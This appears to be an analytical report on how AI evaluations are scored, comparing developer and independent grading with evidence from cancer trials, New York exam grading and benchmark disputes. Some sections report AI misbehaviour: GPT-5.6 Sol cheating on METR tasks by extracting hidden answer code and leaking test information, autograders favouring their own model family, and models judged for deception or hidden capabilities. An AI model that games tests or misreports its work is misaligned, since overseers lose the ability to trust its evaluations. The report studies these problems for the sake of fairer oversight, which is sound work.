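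The clinicians still rated the AI answers clearly higher, with an average of 4.37 against 3.58 for the human answers and a 95 percent interval of 0.69 to 0.87 for the estimated difference. But the ICC for a single clinician's ratings was 0.154 among the AI answers and 0.045 among the human ones. Graders like these can compare two systems over hundreds of answers, but they can't reliably judge whether a particular answer is good enough.

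Narrower questions seem to help. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, asks graders only whether a reply meets a specific criterion. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagree in about 22.5 percent of cases. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.512, still below the 0.60 that McHugh considers adequate. Clearer prompts would probably not close the gap, because the kind of uncertainty they could remove explained only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement on HealthBench.

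If a central body did this kind of scoring, comparisons between companies would be much fairer. If one company hired psychiatrist A and another hired psychiatrist C, their average scores for boundaries could differ by 1.7 points on identical replies. A shared panel would remove that difference and spread the cost of hiring enough experts. When the ICC for a single grader is 0.27, about eight graders must score each reply for their average to reach a reliability of 0.75. For clinical accuracy, where the ICC is 0.087, it takes about 32.

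However, averaging A's and C's scores produces a standard that neither of them holds. Jafari and colleagues object to this kind of averaging and want AI developers to preserve the disagreement and learn from it. But a body that has to pass or fail a model would need to decide whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, and write the answer into the rubric. Almost anyone could then apply that rule, including the developer's own staff.

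### Answers that somebody can check

Graders can agree closely when they use a detailed answer key. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026), three instructors independently marked 1,200 short answers from a command-line exam. Students wrote the answers, but tests of AI agents often involve similar commands. The rubric listed accepted solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single instructor's marks was 0.949, and two instructors' scores typically differed by 0.028 marks on questions worth 0.25 to 1.25.

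The answers were also easy to tell apart. On average, the instructors gave full marks to 557 answers and zero to 350, together about three-quarters of the total. The same instructors would probably have a lower ICC on a set of half-right answers.

Even with this level of agreement, instructors differed on who passed. One failed 44.8 percent of the students and another failed 39.1 percent. Graders would have the same problem with AI models close to a safety threshold.

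Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues then gave the answers to four language models, with and without the rubric. The rubric raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's agreement with the instructors' consensus from 0.829 to 0.888, and GPT 5.2's from 0.779 to 0.847. With the rubric, the best and worst models were 0.044 apart, less than the rubric had added to any of them. The models remained less reliable than the instructors, and the gap may be larger than the reported one, because only the instructors' ICC counts constant differences in severity as disagreement. Agreement also fell on more complex commands.

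Central scoring would change little for answers like these. If the developer publishes the answers and the key, anyone can re-mark the answers and find any errors. A central body would be more useful for writing the key and testing it for loopholes.

### Autograders on open-ended work

Most AI outputs have no answer key, and having experts read all of them is too expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a language model as the grader, or autograder. It tested them on student essays, written answers about biology, records of agents trying to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. It measured the gap between the autograder's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale.

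The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for one score, did best. Its error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline autograders. These baselines were weak, consisting of two small models trained for grading and GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap OpenAI model. Splitting the rubric into weighted parts, asking a model to rewrite it, and using software to optimise the prompt all did worse than the simplest method.

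In several cases the best autograder was at least as accurate as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend using autograders to replace or supplement non-expert graders. But the comparison involved only three administrative assistants, who marked 47 essays, and three research assistants, who marked 48 biology answers. It provides little evidence about replacing experts, and Dev and colleagues want benchmark developers to check their autograders against experts before using them.

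The experts' scores also need checking. Only one biologist graded each DNA-ordering record, so nobody knows how much a second biologist would have disagreed.

Li and colleagues used 12 graduate students as human graders and found that reliability varied with the type of work. Their results on the 0-to-5 scale are for panel averages, so the table uses the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of a single grader. The last column shows how closely the average human score matched the average model score. Each row covers only 25 items, so the figures are rough.

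| What they scored | One person | One model | People and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity of a statement | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Moral choices | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The models agreed with each other more than people did about toxicity and moral choices. That could mean they were better graders, but they may also have learned the same opinions from similar training data. On summaries, a single model was much less reliable than a single person. A developer that tested its autograder mainly on tasks like sentence similarity could therefore be far too confident about using it on long, open-ended answers. The models in both studies, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are well behind the best available in late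 2026, and newer models may do better.

HealthBench's autograder, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians at a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1, and "macro" means that "yes" and "no" verdicts count equally. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that the autograder could hardly do much better when physicians disagree so often.

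That is a fair defence of the autograder's accuracy on a typical item, but it doesn't make one autograder as good as a group of physicians, whose differences partly cancel out. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* also notes that easy cases dominate the overall figure, and suggests testing autograders specifically on cases where physicians disagree.

A central body could make autograder scores more comparable by fixing the model, the prompt and the scale. When Li and colleagues had Mistral's model score chatbot replies on three different scales and converted the results to a common range, the three sets of scores agreed at only 0.479. Two companies could therefore use the same autograder with different scales and get scores that aren't comparable. But companies could also agree on these settings and run the autograder themselves, with outsiders rerunning a sample.

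### When a developer's own model is the judge

An autograder may prefer answers from its own family of models. Dubois and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which language models gave higher scores to their own output. This matters for HealthBench because its grader, GPT-4.1, is an OpenAI model, and the benchmark can also score OpenAI's models.

To measure how much autograders favour models from their own family, testers need graders from at least two families to score models from both. Suppose company A's autograder gives A's model 80 points and B's model 70, while B's autograder gives them 72 and 74. If each autograder adds the same bonus to its own company's model, the bonus is 6 points and A's model is really 4 points better. But the scores would be the same if A's autograder added 12 points and B's added none, and then B's model would be 2 points better. Human scores for some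 of the answers could help decide between these explanations, provided the humans don't favour either model.

The statistical framework that Dubois and colleagues propose does this with many answers at once. Their example used simulated scores from a human and two autograders. The estimates suggested self-preference, but the uncertainty ranges partly overlapped, so they concluded they would need more data to be sure.

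*JHealthBench-L* also reports a model's rank under a second autograder if the model and the main autograder come from the same developer. A large change in rank would be a warning that the main autograder may be biased, although the second autograder could also be biased.

Moving the scoring to a central body wouldn't remove this problem if the body used one company's model as the judge, because that company could gain an advantage over every rival. The body could exclude each company's autograder when scoring that company's models, but then different panels would score different companies, and differences in how severely the panels grade would return. The body would do better to have every autograder score every model, estimate the favouritism and correct for it with human scores.

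None of these studies had a developer's own graders and independent graders score the same work, so they can't show how much a financial stake shifts scores. *JHealthBench-L* comes closest, because it compared its English-language graders with physicians' verdicts from the public HealthBench data on 412 items, though no company's launch depended on the result. Those graders matched the physicians with an F1 of about 0.67, compared with 0.728 among the physicians.

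### Judgements about intent or deception

In some safety tests, graders judge whether a model deliberately misled its user or hid what it could do. None of the studies above measured agreement on such judgments. The nearest comparison is perhaps the psychiatrists' scores for the likelihood of harm, which had an ICC of 0.161. The psychiatrists had to guess what an unseen user would do after reading a reply. Graders of deception must make a similar guess about a model's reasons, which is a reason to expect low agreement, though graders who could read the model's reasoning might agree more.

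Testers can avoid part of the problem by asking what a model did instead of what it intended. AISI's definition of cheating doesn't require intent, so a grader only has to check whether the model broke a rule or left the permitted scope. With a complete log, a grader can determine whether the model claimed to have run a test that it never ran, but not whether it meant to deceive. Who does the scoring matters less wherever testers can replace questions about intent with questions about actions.

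A central body would apply one convention to every company for the remaining questions about intent, but its verdicts wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. It could check their accuracy by testing its graders on models that researchers had trained to deceive, where the right answer is known. Independence probably matters most for this kind of scoring. When a transcript supports both an innocent and a damaging explanation, a developer's graders can choose the innocent one without breaking any rule, and a developer's autograder may do the same for a model from its own family.

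## What medicine and schools found when work was scored twice

Cancer researchers have compared local and central scoring in dozens of trials and usually find that both give nearly the same estimate of how much better one treatment is than another. But in New York, teachers who graded their own school's exams raised more than 40 percent of the scores that would have fallen just short of a pass. Much of the difference comes from how people used the scores, since the trials mostly compared two groups of patients, while the exams had a fixed pass mark.

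### Two readings of the same scan

Patients in a cancer trial have regular scans, and a reader judges from each one whether the tumours have shrunk, grown or stayed about the same. Researchers use these readings to calculate progression-free survival, the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies. They also calculate the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours vanish or shrink by a set amount. Most trials of solid tumours follow published criteria called RECIST, but the reader still has to choose which tumours to measure and judge whether a new spot is a new tumour.

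The local investigator is a doctor at the patient's hospital, who can also examine the patient and ask about symptoms. In an open-label trial, this doctor knows which treatment the patient is getting. In a double-blind trial, neither the doctor nor the patient knows. For blinded independent central review, the hospital sends the scans to outside radiologists who don't know the treatment and see little other clinical information. These radiologists are fewer than the local investigators and share the same training, so they should be more consistent.

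A doctor who knows which treatment each patient receives may be slow to declare that a patient on the new drug is getting worse. The doctor may also declare too early that a patient in the comparison group is getting worse, so that the patient can switch to a drug that might work. Both mistakes make the new drug look better. A doctor worried about side effects could err the other way and take a patient off the new drug too soon.

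Central review depends on trial scans, which hospitals stop taking once the local investigator declares that the cancer has progressed. If the central radiologist disagrees, there are no later scans to show when the cancer actually progressed. An outside grader of AI systems would face the same problem if the developer ended a test as soon as it thought it had the answer.

### Trials that compare two groups

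Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review*, pooled every randomised trial supported by the drug company Roche from 2006 to 2020 that had both kinds of reading. The trials included more than 32,000 patients. They compared hazard ratios for progression. A hazard ratio is the rate at which patients on the new drug get worse or die, divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a lower figure means a better drug.

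On average, the hazard ratio from central readings was 1.044 times the one from the hospital doctors' readings, with a 95 percent interval from 1.009 to 1.081. If the doctors' readings gave a hazard ratio of 0.70, the central readings would typically give about 0.73. The gap was larger in open-label trials (1.062) than in double-blind ones (1.014), where the interval included 1, meaning no difference.

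Individual trials varied more than the average suggests. In 17 of 55 comparisons, the central hazard ratio was more than 15 percent higher than the local one, and these tended to be smaller trials. The two readings agreed on statistical significance in 40 of the 46 comparisons with a formal test. In five of the other six, the benefit was significant only in the local reading. A split at least that favourable to the drug would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias, although in the expected direction.

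Lian and colleagues, who all work for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, conclude that companies could often do without central review, which is slow and expensive. Their data can't fully support that conclusion, because most of the trials included central review in the plan from the start, and the researchers accept that knowing this may have made the local investigators more careful.

Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023), a group of mostly academic researchers in Japan, got a similar result for open-label trials in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*. They divided the local hazard ratio by the central one, so a figure below 1 means that local investigators made the drug look better. The figure was 0.95 (95 percent interval 0.91 to 0.98). For response rates, they compared odds ratios and found no difference (1.00, interval 0.91 to 1.09).

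However, many trials used both kinds of reader and published only one set of results. Both sets were available in 92 of 149 reports for progression and in 74 of 136 for response. Funada and colleagues emailed 121 authors for missing details, and only one sent enough. If researchers tended to leave out the readings that disagreed, the true gap is larger than the published one.

The INTEGRATE trial tested the drug regorafenib against a placebo in 147 eligible patients with advanced stomach or oesophageal cancer. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* (Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports that central reviewers disagreed with the hospitals about 8 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.39 with the hospitals' dates and 0.40 after central review. But the trial was double-blind, and for most patients the reviewers read the hospitals' written scan reports instead of the images, so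 they could easily have missed a misread scan.

Independent radiologists read the images for 20 patients and eventually agreed with the hospital on 18. The first radiologist initially disagreed with the hospital in 6 cases, and a second sided with the hospital in 4 of them. In the two unresolved cases, the two outside radiologists disagreed with each other, so a central verdict can be wrong too.

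### Why errors cancel in a comparison

Local investigators can overestimate response rates and still compare treatments fairly. Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, examined 21 phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally compare a new treatment with an existing one. Local response rates were on average 20 percent higher than central ones, so a central rate of 10 percent would typically be 12 percent locally. But the inflation affected both groups of patients. When the groups were compared using odds ratios, the local and central results differed by only about 4 percent, although just four trials reported the figures needed for this comparison.

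For example, suppose 30 percent of patients truly respond to a new drug and 20 percent respond to the old one. If local investigators inflate both rates by a fifth, they report 36 and 24 percent. The new drug still appears to work 1.5 times as often as the old one, and the odds ratio rises only from 1.71 to 1.78, also about 4 percent.

When one score has to meet a fixed cutoff, as with a safety limit for AI models, nothing cancels the errors. If the trial has no comparison group and the company will continue only if at least 35 percent of patients respond, the same inflation turns a failure into a pass.

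Many early trials lack a comparison treatment. Of the 17 phase 2 trials that Dello Russo and Navarra examined, 10 had only one group, and most of the others had no comparison treatment either. Response rates scored by local investigators were on average 24 percent higher than those scored by central reviewers, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 48 percent. In one group of 97 kidney cancer patients, local investigators counted 21 responses and central reviewers counted 5. Without that group, the average difference would be about 14 percent. The size of the inflation is therefore uncertain, but it matters because regulators increasingly approve drugs based on response rates in early trials.

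In the same phase 2 trials, local and central readers differed by only about 5 percent on how long patients went without progression. They agreed less on response, even though they used the same images and criteria. Dello Russo and Navarra suggest that it is harder to tell a partial response from a stable tumour than to see that a tumour has grown. Response also depends on fewer scans.

Errors cancel only if they are similar in both groups. Sjoquist and colleagues simulated trials of 150 patients in which the drug had a true hazard ratio of 0.75. They moved the date of progression four weeks later for some patients on the drug and four weeks earlier for the same share on placebo. The average hazard ratio fell to 0.67 with 10 percent of patients affected and to 0.60 with 20 percent, so a modestly effective drug looked much better than it was. These shifts were large, since the typical placebo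 patient got worse within four weeks. When they instead moved 20 percent of the dates in random directions in both groups, the main harm was a drop in the chance of detecting the drug's effect, from 38 to 32 percent.

### When a patient needs a minimum score

Some psychiatric trials combine a comparison with a cutoff, because patients must be ill enough to join. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (Targum and Catania, 2019) compared two scores for each of 3,736 interviews in five depression trials. A rater at the clinic conducted and scored each interview, and a remote rater scored a recording without knowing which visit it came from. The overall intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two scores was 0.947.

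At the screening visit, the clinics' scores averaged almost 1 point higher than the remote scores on a scale from 0 to 60. At other visits the average gap was about 0.2 points or less. The clinics may have raised patients' scores to get them over the minimum for entry. But clinic raters also scored the most severely ill patients higher than the remote raters did at every visit, and a minimum score applied at the next visit too, where the gap was only 0.22 points. Targum and Catania worked for a company that sold the remote scoring, so they had an interest in showing it was useful. Their results are at most a hint that a cutoff distorts scores, and the evidence from New York's schools is far stronger.

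### Grading at the pass mark in New York

New York students take the Regents examinations to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, and for most of the period from 2004 to 2010 the important cutoffs were 55 and 65. Teachers at the student's own school graded the papers using detailed scoring instructions. Two teachers rated each essay, and a third stepped in if their ratings were far apart.

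Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied how teachers inflated scores and what happened once reforms stopped them. Nobody had graded all the papers a second time, so they looked at the pattern of scores on about 1.6 million New York City exams. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cutoffs to estimate how many students should have landed on each score near a cutoff. Too few students scored just below the cutoffs, and too many scored at or just above them. On the history exam, students were 14 times as likely to get a 65 as a 64, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education.

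Dee and colleagues estimated from the missing and extra scores that teachers had inflated 43.9 percent of the scores that were close enough to a cutoff to push over it, or about 6 percent of all core exams. Their method can't detect teachers who were equally generous with every paper, because the curve would still be smooth, so total inflation could have been greater.

School rules gave teachers an opportunity to raise scores by requiring a second grading of maths and science papers that scored from 60 to 64, but not of papers just above the pass mark. Even honest graders would pass too many students under such a rule, because it corrects only the mistakes that hurt a student. But Dee and colleagues show that honest corrections don't explain the pattern, since almost all the extra scores on these exams were exactly at the cutoffs.

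Newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011. That May, the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers near the pass mark. In 2012, some schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools graded the papers at central sites, and by June 2013 the whole city graded this way. The table gives the estimated share of scores near the 65 cutoff that teachers inflated on the June exams.

| Year | Pilot schools | Other schools | Grading rules |
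|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | Local grading, with re-scoring near the pass mark |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | Local grading, with no re-scoring |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% | Central grading in pilot schools only |
| 2013 | About zero | About zero | Central grading in all schools |

The ban on re-scoring, together with the bad publicity, removed roughly four-fifths of the inflation while teachers were still grading their own school's papers. Central grading removed the rest. The 2012 comparison is good evidence for the effect of central grading, because the pilot schools and the others had similar past results. But Dee and colleagues can't tell whether central grading would have worked without the ban. The central graders were also teachers, with much the same training as the graders they replaced, so greater expertise is unlikely to explain the improvement.

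Money and official pressure don't seem to have been the main motives. In an experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to exam results, schools with bonuses inflated 41.3 percent of the scores near a cutoff, compared with 44.2 percent in schools without them. Schools that had missed federal targets inflated scores about as often as schools that had met them. The rate depended more on which teachers graded the exams. Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

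*Assessments in Education* (2022) describes a similar example from Sweden, where Diamond and Persson found that high school teachers inflated test scores despite having no direct incentive to do so. The teachers mainly raised the scores of students who had done worse than their earlier results predicted, and may have believed they were correcting an unlucky result.

### What carries over to AI

A developer testing whether its model has crossed a danger threshold is in much the same position as a New York school or a company running a single-arm trial. It compares one score with a fixed cutoff, so a consistent bias in its scoring doesn't cancel out as it would in a comparison between two groups. Local investigators in cancer trials also apply published criteria written by others, whereas developers often set their own thresholds in terms as loose as "material uplift". The reassuring results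 from two-group trials are therefore weak evidence that developers can reliably score their own models against a threshold.

In AI evaluations, the direction of the bias would also depend on the test. Teachers had a reason to raise scores, and trial investigators mostly have a reason to favour the new drug. An AI developer benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, but from a high one on a test of usefulness or of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. An outside grader who needs the developer's goodwill has a reason to lean the same way, while one who fears the blame for clearing a dangerous model has a reason to be too strict.

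Developers can get some of the protection of a comparison group by mixing transcripts from the new model with transcripts from an older, well-understood one and hiding from the graders which is which. If the graders are too lenient with both, the difference between the models will still be roughly right. A test of how much a model helps novices can likewise include a group who work without it. Neither method corrects for lenient grading when a threshold depends on the new model's score alone, such as success at 20 percent of the tasks.

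New York's ban on re-scoring suggests a cheaper reform. A developer could forbid staff to reopen scores just because the total is close to a threshold, or require them to re-examine the runs that count in its favour as carefully as those that count against it. Anthropic did neither in its survey of 16 employees, when it questioned only the five whose answers implied a high risk. Developers could also hide the running total from graders. In New York, graders had the charts that converted points into final scores, so they could work out how many more points a student needed.

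Some of the bias would probably survive such rules, as it did in the schools that kept local grading in 2012. The teachers' behaviour also suggests that protecting a developer's graders from financial pressure may not be enough, because the graders may still sympathise with colleagues who have spent months building the model.

Generous grading by a developer would also be much harder to detect from its published scores. Dee and colleagues could see the gap at 64 because they had more than a million exams, while a developer may test only a few major models against a threshold each year. If one of them scores just below the line, nobody can tell from the number alone whether the model deserved it or the graders were generous, so somebody outside the company would have to read the transcripts.

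## Frontier models scored by both developers and outsiders

In the best-documented cases where a developer and an outsider published different scores for the same model, most of the gap came from factors such as a different harness, model version or rule for counting runs, rather than from the developer's interest in the result. In one case, a single outsider gave the same model two scores 37 points apart.

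### Two scores from the same scorer

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two headline scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, both from tests that ARC Prize ran itself.

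The tests used different harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction to manage long conversations. The table shows some of the scores, with the cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars.

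| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The better scores were also cheaper.

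OpenAI had already noticed the problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the company describes being puzzled by the model's low scores. It built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, and the score tripled. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

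This supports the developers' argument that outsiders get less out of a model than the company that built it. But the advantage was easy to share, since Astra got a nearly perfect score once ARC Prize used the provider's features, without help from an OpenAI grader.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, one for comparing models and one for showing how well a model does with its maker's tools. People can still misuse the scores if they drop the labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent on that same harness, which is still a large improvement but leaves more than a third of the benchmark unsolved.

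### An earlier gap on a maths benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of them. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent.

Lenient grading probably doesn't explain the difference, because a program can check the answers. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or let the model compute for longer. OpenAI's result also seemed to come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said the released version was a different, smaller model.

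The two tests differed in so many ways that nobody could tell from the scores how much each difference mattered. OpenAI's score may have been accurate for the system it tested, but customers could learn little from it about the one they could buy. An outsider who had tested the December version with OpenAI's settings might have got much the same result.

The benchmark has since become too easy to show differences between the best models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, and Epoch considers that part saturated.

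### Three ways to count a cheating run

The three time horizons that METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) also came from one scorer. METR used the same runs each time and changed only how it counted the runs where the model cheated.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving two properly, failing three and cheating on five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if cheating counts as success, and 40 percent (two out of five) if the tester discards the runs with cheating. Because the time horizon is set at a 50 percent success rate, these tasks would fall within it only if cheating counts as success.

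Sol cheated on several of the longest tasks, which affect a high estimate the most. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for some of those tasks. Even under its standard rule, the 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, Sol could do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks.

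None of the rules measures how well Sol would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The best remedy would be to close these loopholes and run the tasks again.

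METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. AISI's definition concerns a task's stated scope and explicit rules. An agent that exploits a bug no rule mentions might therefore be cheating under METR's definition but not AISI's. METR also thinks the prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. For both reasons, cheating rates from different organisations are hard to compare.

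### When the answer key is wrong

A developer and an outsider can also agree on a score because they use the same faulty answer key. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in published software, and scores them by running tests on the corrected code. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for faults. It was long one of the main coding benchmarks.

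In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems (27.6 percent) that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 percent of these, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

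Epoch had a similar problem with FrontierMath. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Both o3 scores that people argued about in 2025 came from the uncorrected benchmark. Repeating the test could have shown whether OpenAI's score was reproducible, but not whether the answer key was right.

OpenAI had an interest in finding tests that rejected correct code, because those tests made its models look worse. Developers have much less reason to look for tests that accept bad code, so a good audit should include a sample of the answers that passed, as well as the problems that models often fail.

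### How fast AI research is moving at Anthropic

Some important questions about AI have no answer key, such as how much AI systems are speeding up the development of better ones. If they speed it up a great deal, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the pace from rising further.

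The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, estimates of how efficient the training methods had become, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic also gave METR a great deal of staff time but withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

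*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's analysis of the newest models therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had produced.

The main evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

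The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, such as ones with different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

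*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the blog Forecasting AI Futures, raised the opposite possibility about an earlier Anthropic model. It suggests that the company may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate Anthropic's index compared with Epoch's. But inflation affects the growth rate only if its size changes over time. If every Anthropic model scored 5 points too high, the index would still rise at the right speed, but it would rise too fast if newer models had more of this tuning than older ones.

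METR was confident that the faster progress was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to credit AI.

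METR gave little weight to employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. But a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may produce nothing useful.

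Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but they weren't confident because their view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as they learned more. They also warned that progress on tasks with checkable answers might overstate progress on other work, and that Anthropic's earlier growth might have been unusually slow. However, further automation could make progress faster than they estimated.

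Readers can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of the possible obstacles. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence. It wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

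Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could increase the risks that worry METR. That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but it doesn't explain why a second group of outsiders couldn't check the evidence in private. A second check would matter here because METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

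Two other details affect how far readers can rely on the assessment. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

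### Nearly the same number, but a different verdict

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. The blogger thezvi collects several of them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The table compares estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before.

| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
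|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times |

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty and smaller than the gap between METR's own two analyses. Nothing in these figures suggests that Anthropic's graders were trying to make the acceleration look small.

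Anthropic and METR disagreed about what to tell the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

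The two sides may also have meant slightly different things by a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's headline figure compares the present pace with the past. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. The speedup from AI would then be

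2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times.

METR's October estimate could be right even if AI hasn't doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. If AI accounted for the whole increase, the speedup from AI would be a factor of 2. Since METR's 80 percent is a rough guess, we can't tell from the evidence whether the actual speedup is above or below 2.

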